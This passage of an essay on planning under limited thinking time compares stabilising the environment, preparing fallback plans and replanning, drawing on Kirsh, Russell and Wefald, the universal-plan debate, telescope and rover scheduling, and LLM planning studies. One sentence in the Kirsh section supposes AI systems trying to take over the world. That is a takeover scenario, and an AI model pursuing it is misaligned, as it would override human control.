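| Use of plans | A traveller arrives at every conference as late as he can, and leaves as late as he can on the last day | How to plan around each conference programme |
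| Cues | Someone leaves a paper on the desk to read the next day | How to remember the paper |

Putting glasses away changes the environment by making the kitchen vary less, but the conference traveller changes only his own behaviour. His plan works for most conferences because it already deals with the main problems, missing classes at home and missing important talks. It will sometimes be worse than a plan made for the occasion, for example if nothing interesting happens on the last day. He has reason to keep using it if such losses are smaller than the effort of planning each trip separately.

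The authors say that keeping a resource in stock works best when the agent no longer has to check whether it is available. A small improvement in reliability may therefore save no thought. Suppose a cook can check for milk in one minute and choose an equally good dish if there is none. If she doesn't check and the milk has run out, she loses 40 minutes. She should check if the chance that there is no milk is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Reducing that chance from 10% to 5% saves her nothing, because she still has to check every time. Reducing it to 1% lets her stop checking, and her expected loss falls from 1 minute to 0.4 minutes.

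Agre and Horswill discuss similar practices under the name "background maintenance". One of their examples is a flashlight that always stays in the car, with fresh batteries, so the driver doesn't have to plan for a breakdown at night before every trip. In another, hospital staff keep instruments and rooms sterile, though they could in principle monitor every patient's infections instead and treat those that became severe. The staff would go on washing their hands even if the hospital temporarily had no patients, so nobody has to decide each time whether washing is necessary.

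Agre and Horswill also wrote Toast, a program that shows how little planning an agent may need in an orderly environment. Toast simulates a short-order cook who makes omelettes, pancakes and toast. At each step it picks something already cooking and looks up the next action in a table. If that action needs a clean spoon and the spoon is dirty, it washes the spoon. It stores no plan and no model of the kitchen, because the state of the food shows what to do next. The kitchen is orderly in that an egg always goes from unbroken to broken, beaten and cooked, any egg will do, and a washed tool is as good as new.

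Toast maintains part of this order by washing its tools, but its designers supplied the rest. They also gave it the rule about washing, so it didn't have to work out that clean tools would be useful. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) similarly rewarded a robot for stability, training it to influence another agent until that agent settled on a single strategy. The robot's behaviour shows that an agent can learn to stabilise its surroundings, but not that an agent with some other goal would do so. Most of this literature is about how to design a good planner. It supports the claim that stabilising can be worthwhile, but provides little evidence about how many goals this holds for.

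### Changing the task or making it easier to think about

In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh distinguishes two ways of improving an environment, both of which can be called "simplifying" it. He represents a task as a network in which the points are situations where the agent has to choose and the links are the actions that lead from one situation to another. An agent can change the network, or leave it as it is and make it easier to think about.

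New Caledonian crows bite twigs from trees to make hooks. With a hook, a crow can reach insects deep inside a hole that it often couldn't reach without one. The hook adds a new action and makes new results possible, so it would be just as useful to a crow that could think without effort.

Kirsh's example of the latter is an 18-month-old girl, ZeeZee, who had twice completed a wooden puzzle and seemed to have memorised where the pieces went. He then gave it to her upside down. She tried the bird in its usual place, where it no longer fitted, and then in another wrong place before finding the right one. Then she turned the whole board the right way up and quickly put in the rest. Turning the board let her use her memory instead of working out the puzzle again, though it didn't bring any piece closer to its place or reduce the physical effort of putting it in.

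A card game shows how large the difference can be. Nine cards numbered 1 to 9 lie on a table, and two players take turns picking one. The first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. Most people find this hard to play well. But the cards can be laid out in a square, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom. Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three cards do, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. With the cards laid out this way, players can see a threat instead of calculating it.

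Kirsh also measured how much people gain from rearranging things. People adding up 30 coins of mixed values were wrong more than half the time when they couldn't touch or point at the coins, about 35% of the time when they could point, and about 20% of the time when they could move them. In a pilot study on picking out the longest of twenty sticks, people who couldn't touch or rearrange the sticks took over 55% more time and made more than three times as many errors as those who could. Moving sticks takes time too, so the people who moved them evidently saved more time in thinking than they used in moving.

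These cases are better evidence for Sotala's idea than most of his own examples, because almost all the benefit comes from having to think less. They also show that the benefit may come from familiarity rather than simplicity. ZeeZee's puzzle had the same number of pieces either way up, but she knew it in only one position. Sotala makes the related point that if AI systems tried to take over the world, destroying existing arrangements could make the world harder for them to understand, because nobody would have studied what was left.

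Changing the network, on the other hand, often makes an environment more complicated. Kirsh notes that once chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts, they benefit from distinguishing nuts they can crack by hand, nuts that need a stone and nuts they can't crack at all. They then have new tasks, such as sorting nuts and looking after stones. An agent has reason to accept having more to think about if it gains enough from a new tool.

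### When stabilising is worth the cost

The main factors can be combined into a simple condition. Let *n* be the number of later decisions that stabilising will make easier, *s* the planning saved per decision, *d* any direct gain and *c* the cost, all measured in the same units. An agent does better to stabilise than to leave things alone if

*n* × *s* + *d* > *c*.

Suppose a carpenter can spend 30 minutes sorting her screws, and will then find the right one a minute faster each time. If the sorting itself brings no direct gain, she recovers her 30 minutes after 30 searches and saves a minute on each search after that. If she expects only ten searches before she retires, she should leave the screws unsorted.

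Upkeep reduces the saving. If putting the leftover screws back in the right box takes 20 seconds each time, she saves only 40 seconds per search and needs 45 searches to make up the time she spent sorting. The direct gain can also be negative, as it would be for the driver with two roads. Kirsh warns that a change may help with one task and hurt another. A stone left beside a nut tree saves a chimpanzee from looking for one, but may also attract predators.

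A minute may be worth more at some times than at others. If the carpenter sorts her screws on a quiet afternoon but searches for them while a customer is waiting, a minute saved might be worth three minutes spent. Ten searches are then enough to make up for the time she spent sorting. Kirsh gives the same explanation for why squirrels store nuts. They gather them in autumn, when nuts are plentiful, and eat them in winter, when finding one takes much more work. He adds that an agent should do more maintenance if it doesn't know when it will next have the chance.

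The carpenter may not know how many more searches she will make. If there is a 5% chance after each search that she will never need another screw, she will make 20 searches on average, which isn't enough to justify the sorting. The number of later decisions also depends on the goal. Gallow's agent, which wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, may have hardly any decisions left to simplify, while an agent that wants to run a dairy for fifty years has many.

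Even when stabilising meets the condition, another option may be better, as the keypad lock was better than the hook. The carpenter might stick labels on her existing boxes, which takes 10 minutes and saves 40 seconds per search. The table gives her net saving in minutes.

| Searches | Sorting | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | −3 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 120 | 90 | 70 |

With 40 searches ahead of her, sorting would be worth the effort, but labels would still be the better choice. Agents can also avoid difficult situations instead of changing them. Kirsh mentions birds that reject a nesting site if building there would be too hard, and keep looking for an easier one.

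### Deciding how much to think

The condition treats the planning saved per decision as a fixed amount, but an agent can also decide how much to plan. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each step of thinking as an act with its own expected utility. Thinking has no value in itself on this approach. It is useful only if it leads the agent to choose a better act, and its net value is

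E[utility of the act chosen after thinking] − E[utility of the act chosen now] − cost of the time used.

Suppose a courier can take route A, which always takes 30 minutes, or route B, whose time changes daily. Each morning she receives a list of the delays on every stretch of route B. Before adding them up, she thinks B is equally likely to take 21 or 45 minutes. If she doesn't add them up, she takes A, because B's average is 33 minutes. If she does, she takes B when it will take 21 minutes and A otherwise, so her average journey is (21 + 30)/2 = 25.5 minutes. Adding up the delays therefore saves her an average of 4.5 minutes of travel. If the addition takes her six minutes, she should ignore the list and take A.

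This resembles the value of information, except that the courier already has the information. Standard expected-utility theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, which implies that she would know the total as soon as she received the list. Russell and Wefald's approach covers agents that have to work out what follows from what they know.

Now suppose the courier can get the list in a clearer format, which lets her add up the delays in one minute instead of six. Before, she didn't add them up and spent 30 minutes on route A. With the clearer list, she averages 25.5 + 1 = 26.5 minutes, so she saves 3.5 minutes a day. If it took her 35 minutes to arrange the new format, she would recover that time after ten days, not the seven it would take if she saved five minutes a day. In general, stabilising the environment saves an agent less than the full reduction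 in planning time if the agent would otherwise have made a quick guess.

An old objection to this approach is that if every decision about thinking needs another decision to justify it, the courier can never begin. Working out whether adding up the delays is worthwhile also takes time, so she should first work out whether that is worthwhile, and so on without end.

Russell and Wefald avoided part of the difficulty with an approximation. Their programs estimated the value of only the next step of thinking, as if they had to act immediately afterwards. This estimate takes little computation, but it undervalues steps that are useful only in combination. Their approach also does not explain why the agent should use that approximation rather than another.

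A better reply is that an agent can have a good rule for thinking without having to justify it. The courier may have learned from a few bad mornings that the list isn't worth reading. Evolution or a designer can also supply a rule that the agent never examines. Russell and Devika Subramanian made this idea precise in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by asking which program would score best on a given machine in a given range of environments, when the score reflects all the time the program spends thinking. That program is the best one available whether or not it can prove this, so the regress never starts. Finding the program may be very difficult, but that work falls to the designer.

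The regress therefore means that agents must at some level stop calculating and rely on a rule, though they may still be able to take into account the time and effort that thinking takes. This affects how closely one should expect real agents to follow the stabilising condition. A person who always tidies up before starting work will sometimes waste time on it, but may still do better than someone who stops to calculate each time whether tidying is worthwhile. Such habits fit the situations in which the agent acquired them, but can lead it to stabilise too much or too little elsewhere.

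### Do more capable agents have less reason to simplify?

The faster an agent thinks, the less time a simpler environment saves it on each decision. If the carpenter could search ten times as fast, sorting her screws would save her only six seconds per search, and she would need 300 searches to recover the 30 minutes she spent sorting. If she could also sort ten times as fast, she would again need only 30 searches. Greater capability makes stabilising less attractive only if it speeds up planning more than it speeds up stabilising. This may be common, since an agent could come to think much faster without being able to move the screws any faster.

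However, less capable agents don't always gain the most. Suppose several couriers differ in how quickly they can add up the delays, and the clearer format cuts each courier's time to a sixth. The table shows how many minutes each would save per day on average, if each reads the list only when it is worth reading.

| Time with the old list | Time with the clearer list | Saved per day |
|---|---|---|
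| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 0 |
| 12 minutes | 2 minutes | 2.5 |
| 6 minutes | 1 minute | 3.5 |
| 1 minute | 10 seconds | 0.8 |

The slowest courier gains nothing, because even the clearer list takes too long to be worth reading. The fastest gains little, because the old list was already easy to read. The incentive is strongest for couriers in between, for whom the clearer format makes thinking worthwhile.

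All this assumes that the problem stays the same. More capable agents may take on harder problems, and then the time saved by simplifying the environment need not shrink. Suppose planning time doubles with each additional interacting part, as it would for someone who had to check every combination of the switches. An agent that becomes 1,024 times as fast can handle only ten more parts in the same time. If it moves on to problems with ten more parts, planning takes as long as before, and removing one part still halves that time. If planning time grows more slowly than this, perhaps because the agent discovers shortcuts, the same increase in speed lets it handle more additional parts, and the incentive to simplify is weaker.

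Whether the agent moves on to harder problems depends on its goal. The agent that wants a quart of milk delivered can stop once the problem is easy. One that wants as much milk as possible could always try to manage more farms, so it might still be short of time to think, however fast it thinks. The claim that capable agents have an equally strong incentive therefore depends on whether they can keep pursuing their goals on a larger scale and whether the harder problems are worth solving.

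People seem to keep arranging their surroundings as they become more skilled. In *The Intelligent Use of Space*, Kirsh (1995) studied videos of cooking, packing and assembly, mostly by experts or near-experts, and found that they constantly rearranged things as they worked. Short-order cooks, for example, grouped the ingredients for each order and left a knife beside the ingredient they would use next, as if to mark their place. Kirsh thinks experts can act with little conscious planning partly because they structure their workplaces this way. But a professional cook also makes far more omelettes than a beginner, so these habits may reflect how many decisions lie ahead as much as the cook's ability.

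Kirsh also suspects that rearranging things to make them easier to think about is largely confined to humans, although other animals may do something similar on a smaller scale. If he is right, the most intelligent animals also do the most to reduce how much thinking they need to do. That could be because they attempt harder tasks, or because an animal has to be fairly clever to notice that moving something would make a problem easier. In the second case, less capable agents may have a strong incentive to simplify their surroundings but be unable to act on it.

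## When a fallback plan is worth preparing in advance

An expected-utility maximiser that thinks instantly and without effort doesn't need to work out its fallback plans early, except in cases like *Pay for Ignorance*, where it gains by committing itself. It does need to take physical precautions in advance, such as leaving a spare set of keys next door, and to allow for possible failures when it chooses its main plan. For example, a driver choosing a route across a desert should consider which roads have garages, but he can wait until he breaks down to decide which garage to ring.

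An agent has further reasons to prepare when thinking takes time. It may be too busy to think when something goes wrong, or have to respond before it can work out what to do. Some failures also leave it with no good response unless it has prepared one.

### The preparation rule

Let *p* be the probability of some event, and let *a* be the advantage of a prepared response over an improvised one if the event happens. Let *c* be the cost of preparing, including the time spent thinking, which the agent pays whether or not the event happens. Preparing is better than improvising if

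*p* × *a* > *c*.

For the woman's spare keys, *p* is 0.05 and *a* is 80 − 20 = 60, so she should arrange the spare set if its daily burden is less than 3.

Suppose the organiser of a village fair is considering four things that might go wrong. The last column shows *c*/*a*, the probability of each event at which she would break even on a plan for it.

| Event | Probability | Advantage of a plan | Cost | Net gain | Break-even probability |
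|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.30 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Parked cars block an ambulance | 0.02 | 500 | 4 | 6 | 0.008 |
| The band arrives late | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| The river floods the field | 0.001 | 1,000 | 3 | −2 | 0.003 |

She should prepare for the rain and the ambulance. The late band is the most probable of the four events, but it isn't worth planning for, because she can deal with it almost as well on the day. A plan would help most in a flood, but a flood is too improbable to justify preparing one.

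The advantage depends on how much the plan would help, not on how bad the event is. If a flood would ruin the fair whatever she did, a plan for it would have no advantage and she shouldn't spend any time on one. One preparation may also help with several events, in which case she should add up *p* × *a* for all of them before comparing the total with the cost. A large tent might be too expensive as a precaution against rain alone but worth hiring if it would also give shade in a heatwave.

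This rule is difficult to apply to rare events. If the chance of a flood were one in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the plan would have a net gain of 2, and the organiser may have no way of telling which figure is right. In *Planning for Murphy's Law*, Musliner and Krebsbach (1996) report that such detail about probabilities is relatively unimportant in mission-critical work, and recommend planning as if anything bad that can happen will happen. This advice fits the rule when the advantage is enormous compared with the cost. If a plan costs 3 and would save 3,000,000, the agent should make it for any probability above one in a million, so a precise estimate hardly matters. But an agent that doesn't have time to prepare for everything still needs some idea of which events are more likely.

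The rule also shows why replanning is often sensible, because an agent that waits uses planning time only if the event happens. Suppose a plan takes ten minutes to work out and is equally good whether the agent makes it now or later. If a minute is always worth the same, waiting is better unless the event is certain. If a minute during the emergency is worth five minutes now, a plan made then uses the equivalent of 50 minutes, so the agent should plan ahead when the probability of the event is more than one in five. A deadline strengthens the case for preparing, because an agent with only two minutes to respond can't finish a ten-minute plan and has to act on whatever it has thought of by then.

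### Planning for everything

No real agent can apply the rule to every possible course of events. A task with ten steps, each of which can turn out in four ways, has 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 possible paths. A complete contingency plan has to specify an action for each of the 349,525 situations in which the agent might have to take a step. Working out the plan would take about four days at one second per situation.

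Most of these paths may be very improbable. If each step has a 90% chance of going as expected, there is about a 35% chance that they all do and about a 74% chance of at most one surprise. Only 31 paths have at most one surprise, and 436 have at most two. Those 436 are about one in 2,400 of all the paths, but there is a 93% chance that the actual path is among them. The other 7% could still matter if it included most of the disasters.

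In the late 1980s, researchers argued about whether a plan could cover every possible situation. Marcel Schoppers proposed in 1987 that robots be given "universal plans". *On the Size of Reactive Plans* explains that a universal plan gives the next step for whatever state the robot is in, rather than a sequence of steps leading to the goal. An unexpected event therefore needs no special treatment. Schoppers's example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby wandered around knocking them over.

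Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued that such plans would usually be far too large. Suppose a robot has *n* sensors that each read yes or no, and every combination of readings is possible. It then has 2<sup>*n*</sup> situations to deal with. Even if it only has to decide in each one whether to act or wait, there are 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> possible universal plans. Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits that one can build from *g* logic gates. Each gate is one of 16 types, and each of its two inputs can come from any gate or sensor, so for a robot with a single action there are at most

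16<sup>*g*</sup> × (*g* + *n*)<sup>2*g* + 1</sup>

circuits. A circuit carries out only one plan, so if there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans need more gates. By this count, some plans need at least 63 gates if the robot has ten sensors, about 31,000 if it has twenty, and about 20 million if it has thirty.

Ginsberg also doubted that anyone could work out a good response in advance, even to the baby. He might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, depending on details such as whose baby it was. He thought an agent in an uncertain world had to observe its situation and think before acting.

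Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions and could equally well show that vision is impossible. Real tasks have structure, which can make a plan much smaller. Ginsberg had used the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of blocks it is shown. He said it acts correctly in every one of the roughly 10<sup>56</sup> arrangements of 45 blocks. The part of Blockhead that decides what to do has only 152 gates.

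Blockhead keeps track of a few places in the scene with movable markers. It marks the lowest block of the stack it has to copy, then finds another block with the same letter. If there are blocks on top of that one, it moves them to the table one at a time. Then it puts the block in place and repeats the process for the next letter up. It doesn't have to distinguish between the many heaps of blocks that might be in the way, because it clears them all the same way.

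The 152 gates don't include Blockhead's visual system, which does much of the computation. The markers also give it a memory, so it isn't a universal plan by Ginsberg's definition. Blockhead therefore doesn't refute his theorem, but it shows that we can infer little from the theorem about how large a plan for a particular task must be. A contingency plan can be short if the same response works in many situations. For example, "If you are locked out, go next door" applies however the woman came to be locked out.

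Both articles appeared in *AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989), along with a defence by Schoppers and a further reply from Ginsberg. The two sides disagreed less about ordinary contingency plans than the titles suggest. Ginsberg accepted that an agent could feasibly plan for every reasonably likely contingency, and perhaps for the "vaguely likely ones" too. Chapman thought that people's plans can be much simpler than the activity they describe, because sensible people need instructions only where the right action isn't obvious. On his view, a fallback plan can leave much to improvisation.

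### Choosing which contingencies to prepare for

If an agent can prepare for only some of the things that might go wrong, it needs a way to choose which ones. Drummond, Bresina and Swanson (1994), in *Just-In-Case Scheduling*, developed one for a telescope that runs all night without an operator. Each observation that astronomers request has to begin within a certain period. The telescope takes a varying amount of time to find and centre each star, so delays build up during the night. If it finishes one observation too late or too early to begin the next, the schedule breaks.

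One solution is to allow for the worst case by leaving a gap after every observation, but this wastes time on nights when nothing goes wrong. Another is to make a new schedule whenever the old one breaks, but the telescope then stands idle while the computer works. Drummond and colleagues used the hour before twilight instead, when the telescope has nothing else to do. Their program repeats five steps:

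1. Estimate when each observation might start and finish.
2. Find the point at which the schedule is most likely to break.
3. Divide the possible finishing times at that point into those that break the schedule and those that don't.
4. Make an alternative schedule for the case in which it breaks.
5. Add the alternative to the original schedule as a branch.

For the second step, the program multiplies the chance of reaching an observation by the chance that the telescope can't begin it on time. Suppose the night starts at minute 9 and the first observation takes eight to twelve minutes, so it finishes between minutes 17 and 21. If the second observation has to begin by minute 20, and the program treats all the finishing times as equally likely, the schedule has a 25% chance of breaking there. Suppose also that if the telescope begins the second observation on time, it has a 40% chance of being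 unable to begin the third. The chance of a break at the third observation is then 0.75 × 0.4 = 30%, so the program deals with that one first.

Drummond and colleagues tested the method on real observation requests, using a simulator with timings from actual nights of telescope use. The original schedule contained 116 observations. It had about a 40% chance of lasting all night and about a 40% chance of breaking only 14% of the way through. After the program had prepared for ten breaks, the schedule ran for an average of 96% of the night over 1,000 simulated nights. Making one schedule took about a minute, so the program could have made about fifty in an hour.

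The program needed so few branches because most of the risk came from a few points in the schedule. Drummond and colleagues give this as one of three conditions for the method to work well. The original schedule must also have a substantial chance of breaking, and the alternatives must be no more fragile than the schedule they replace. Durations typically varied by only about 2.5% of their average, and the results were worse in simulations with greater variation. The program also made no branches for clouds or wind, so if bad weather broke the schedule, the telescope had to wait for a new one.

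Choosing the most probable break uses *p* but not *a*. Nilufer Onder and Martha Pollack used both in their work on conditional planning in the late 1990s, which included the planner Mahinur (1999). Their approach is to plan first for the contingencies that contribute most to the plan's value, and to stop when the plan is good enough or time runs out.

Richard Dearden and colleagues found a further difficulty in planning for Mars rovers in *Incremental Contingency Planning* (2003). The point where a plan is most likely to fail may be a bad place to add a branch, because by then it can be too late to do anything useful. Suppose a rover has 10 units of energy. It has to drive to a rock, which uses 4 or 6 units with equal probability, then dig a hole and take an infrared picture, which use 3 units each. The hole is worth 2 and the picture 10. If the drive uses 6 units, the rover has only 1 left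 after digging and can't take the picture, so a branch at that point would gain nothing. A branch straight after the drive would let the rover skip the hole and take the picture, which is worth 8 more in half of all cases, for an average gain of 4. Dearden and colleagues therefore started with a simple plan and worked backwards from the goals to estimate how much each possible branch would add to its value, since an exact calculation would take too long.

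Meuleau and Smith (2003), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, looked for the best plan with a fixed number of branch points. They wanted few branch points because scientists and mission staff have to understand and modify a rover's plans, engineers have limited time to simulate them in detail, and the rover has little storage and a slow connection to Earth. A plan with no branch points is a fixed sequence of actions that the rover carries out whatever happens, while the best plan with unlimited branch points is the best policy.

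Their method treats the number of remaining branch points as part of the agent's situation. Let *V*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*, *t*) be the value of the best plan from time *t*, where *x* is the agent's probabilities for the state of the world and *k* is the number of branch points it may still use on any path. At each time, it can do one of two things:

- take the best ordinary action without looking at the result, which leaves it with *k* branch points
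- look, and follow a different plan for each thing it might see, which leaves it with *k* − 1

*V*<sub>*k*</sub> is the larger of the two values. The program first solves the problem with no branch points allowed, working backwards from the end of the plan, then uses those results to solve it with one branch point, and so on.

In one test problem, an agent faces two doors. Opening the one with a tiger behind it scores −10, and opening the other scores 6. Listening scores −1 and indicates the right door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger in a random place. An agent that can't adjust its plan to what it hears should listen at every step, because opening a door at random scores −2 on average. If its plan can branch once, based on what it hears, it can listen and then open the door that sounds safe. This scores an average of −1 + 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 ×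 10 = 2.6 over two steps.

How much a second branch point adds depends on how long the game lasts. The figures below follow from the rules of the game.

| Steps | No branch point | One on each path | Two on each path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 1.6 | 1.86 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.6 | 5.2 |

With three steps, the second branch point adds little because the agent can use it only to listen again before opening a door. With four, the agent can play a full second round, so the second branch point is worth as much as the first. An agent therefore can't assume that the first few branches will bring most of the benefit, as they did for the telescope.

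Finding the best limited plan also takes time. In the tiger problem, Meuleau and Smith's method was much faster than checking every plan, and it did well in a small maze. But in an empty ten-by-ten room, checking every plan was faster, because the agent could reach only a few of the situations that their method took into account.

### When replanning does as well

An agent can also plan without branches. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that does this by ignoring probabilities. It turns an uncertain problem into one with no uncertainty, solves that with a fast planner called FF, and follows the plan until something unexpected happens. It then makes a new plan from its current state.

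The original version of FF-Replan assumes that every action has its most likely result. It won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004, against programs that reasoned about probabilities. A later version treats each possible result as a separate action that the planner can choose, as if one could decide to roll a six. It didn't enter the 2006 competition, but when Yoon and colleagues ran it on that competition's nine sets of problems, it had a higher success rate than the winner on eight of them.

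Replanning worked best when mistakes could be undone. In one set of problems in 2004, FF-Replan might drop a block on the table, but it could always pick it up again. Two other problems involved driving with unreliable tyres. When the driver could call for help after a puncture, FF-Replan reached its destination in all 30 trials. When a puncture without a spare ended the journey, it succeeded in only 7, while another program succeeded in all 30. One route had spare tyres along the way, but FF-Replan had no reason to prefer it because it planned as though punctures never happened.

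A situation from which the agent can no longer reach its goal is called a dead end. Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux analysed the role of dead ends in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (2007). *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions for a problem in which ignoring probabilities leads to worse results:

- There is more than one way to reach the goal.
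- The agent's choices affect which way it goes.
- There is a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing differently, at a point where either choice could still lead to the goal.

Their example is a climber stuck on a roof after his ladder has fallen. If he shouts, someone will certainly put the ladder back. If he climbs down without it, he has a 40% chance of falling and breaking his neck. A planner that assumes the most likely result of each action expects the climb to succeed, as does a planner that can assume any possible result. Both choose the climb because it takes fewer steps than waiting for the ladder, and replanning can't help him if he falls.

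The climber and the driver both have to think about failure in advance, but only the driver has reason to prepare a response to it. He can recover from a puncture if he has a spare, whereas no fallback plan would help the climber if he broke his neck. The climber needs to consider the fall before he chooses how to get down. One planner in the summary does this without preparing any branches, by giving each result a penalty of −log *p*, which is larger for less probable results. A successful climb gets a penalty of −log 0.6, or about 0.51, while getting the ladder back gets none.

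The competition results may make replanning look better than it is. Yoon and colleagues say that most of the problems didn't fully test planning under uncertainty. FF-Replan succeeded in over 80% of the trials on the 2006 tyre problems, partly because many of the problems didn't require a careful choice of route and partly because it was lucky with punctures. Replanning can also take longer to reach the goal. In one set of block problems from 2006, FF-Replan averaged about 73 actions when it succeeded, while a competitor that solved every problem averaged about 37.

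Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, in *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, list four drawbacks of replanning on a rover: limited processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends. A rover that stops to replan might lose the light it needs for a picture, even if it is in no danger. They say the alternatives also have drawbacks, since cautious plans are wasteful and plans with branches are very difficult to make.

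Hiatt and Simmons (2007), in *Towards probabilistic plan management*, describe a system that replans only when a conflict in its plan is likely enough to cause a problem. It also uses probabilities to limit how far ahead it looks. In simulations, this greatly reduced the total time spent replanning.

### How often to plan

The same question has come up for language models that carry out long tasks. A common method has the model reason before every action. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, argue that a model should make a new plan only if the expected improvement over its existing plan is greater than

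cost of the computation + cost of the delay + cost of instability.

This resembles Russell and Wefald's account of the value of thinking, except for the last term, instability, which is the harm done by changing plans too often, for example by abandoning a half-finished task and then returning to it. An ideal agent would not suffer this harm, since it would change its plan only for a better one. Models that make imperfect plans may do worse by planning more, even if the computation used no resources.

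Paglieri and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from 2024, find a route through a network it could only partly see and play Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. The model planned at every step, at longer intervals or never. It did best on both tasks when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network task, it retraced its path most when it planned at every step, which fits the idea that frequent planning made it less consistent. The best interval varied, but they found a similar pattern with another model and another game.

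Models told to plan only when necessary often planned either always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller model, first on examples that contained plans at varying intervals and then by rewarding it for success in Crafter. It scored slightly higher than the untrained 70B model (0.387 against 0.379) while producing 85% less text. Without the initial examples, a model that could choose when to plan did worse after training than one that never planned.

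These experiments concern plans in general, and they don't show how often a model should prepare fallback plans. Both tasks also pause while the model thinks, which removes one of the main reasons for preparing in advance. If the game kept going, planning at every step would presumably do even worse, and a plan made during a quiet moment would be more valuable.

People also seem to limit how much they plan before they start. In *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025) asked people to build towers from virtual blocks that they couldn't move after placing them. A badly placed block could leave a gap that no other block would fit, so a builder who thought only about the next block might reach a dead end.

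In the first experiment, participants could plan one section of a tower for as long as they liked, but then had only four seconds to place each block. They planned for about nine seconds on average and usually succeeded at the first attempt. Binder and colleagues compared these planning times with the number of possibilities a search program considered before finding a solution. When two sections were the same size but one was harder for the program, people spent longer planning the harder one about 66% of the time.

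In further experiments, participants chose which section to build next. They tended to choose sections that made good progress without being hard to plan. Their choices were also consistent with considering how hard the rest of the tower would be to plan, though Binder and colleagues present this only as a possibility. If so, people can take that difficulty into account without working out the later steps in detail. But the blocks behaved predictably, so a participant with a good plan for the tower had little use for a fallback.

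## A worked choice between stabilising, preparing and replanning

Stabilising, preparing a fallback plan and replanning can all be worthwhile, but an agent usually has to choose between them. An invented example shows how the choice depends on how much effort planning takes, what the agent can do and what it knows.

A courier has *T* parcels to deliver, one a day, each to a different address across a river. A delivery is worth 100 to her if the bridge is open. Each day the bridge is closed with probability *p*, regardless of what happened on other days, and she finds out when she gets there. She is risk-neutral and can do one of three things:

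- **Replan.** On a closed day she looks for another way across, and the delivery is worth 60. She loses 10 because the other way is longer and 30 because of the time she spends finding it.
- **Prepare a fallback plan.** She learns the other roads beforehand, at a single cost of *c*. A delivery on a closed day is then worth 90.
- **Stabilise.** She pays *s* once to strengthen the bridge, which then never closes.

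Her expected totals are *T*(100 − 40*p*) if she replans, *T*(100 − 10*p*) − *c* if she prepares, and 100*T* − *s* if she stabilises. Suppose *T* is 100, *c* is 50 and *s* is 200.

| Chance of closure | Replanning | Fallback plan | Stabilising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,960 | 9,940 | 9,800 |
| 0.10 | 9,600 | 9,850 | 9,800 |
| 0.29 | 8,840 | 9,660 | 9,800 |

Replanning is best when *p* is below about 0.017, the fallback plan is best from there up to 0.15, and stabilising is best above 0.15.

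Compared with a bridge that never closes and costs nothing, she loses 40*pT* by replanning, 10*pT* + *c* by preparing and *s* by stabilising. The ranking depends on *pT*, the expected number of closed days. Preparing is better than replanning if she expects more than about 1.7 closed days, and stabilising is better than preparing if she expects more than 15.

### Changing one assumption at a time

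If planning were free and instant, she would know the best way round as soon as she saw the bridge was closed. A closed day would be worth 90 without any preparation, so preparing a fallback plan would help only if the plan required something physical, such as the key to a locked gate. She would strengthen the bridge only if *p* were more than 0.20.

Finding a way round one bridge is easy, but the problem quickly gets harder with more roads. In the Canadian Traveller Problem, any of several roads may be blocked, and the traveller learns whether a road is open only on reaching one end of it. According to *Path Finding under Uncertainty through Probabilistic Inference* (2015), the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A traveller can instead follow each road as far as possible before turning back to try another. On average, a traveller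 using this rule covers no more than the combined length of all the roads.

If there is no other way across the river, a day when the bridge is closed is worth 0 however fast the courier thinks. Strengthening the bridge is then best if *p* is more than 0.02. Having more alternatives makes strengthening less worthwhile. Suppose she can take deliveries worth 99 on her own side of the river, for a total of 9,900. She would never strengthen the bridge, and she would stop crossing it if *p* were more than 0.05. Kirsh calls this kind of avoidance "Just Say No" and mentions that it can have later drawbacks, such as preventing learning.

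With only ten deliveries, she can't have 15 closed days, so strengthening the bridge is never best. She should replan if *p* is below about 0.17 and prepare if it is higher. But if she also has no other way across, strengthening is best when *p* is above 0.20.

The courier might also learn of closures earlier. *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of the Canadian Traveler Problem* (2017) includes a version in which the traveller can check the state of a distant road. Suppose the radio announces closures the evening before, when she isn't in a hurry, and finding a way to the next day's address then costs her only 5. A closed day is now worth 85 without a standing fallback plan, so she needs one only if *p* is more than 0.10.

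| Situation | Replanning is best | Fallback plan is best | Stabilising is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Below 0.017 | 0.017 to 0.15 | Above 0.15 |
| Planning is free and instant | Below 0.20 | Never | Above 0.20 |
| No other way across | Below 0.02 | Never | Above 0.02 |
| Ten deliveries | Below 0.17 | Above 0.17 | Never |
| News the evening before | Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.15 | Above 0.15 |

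### Not knowing how often the bridge closes

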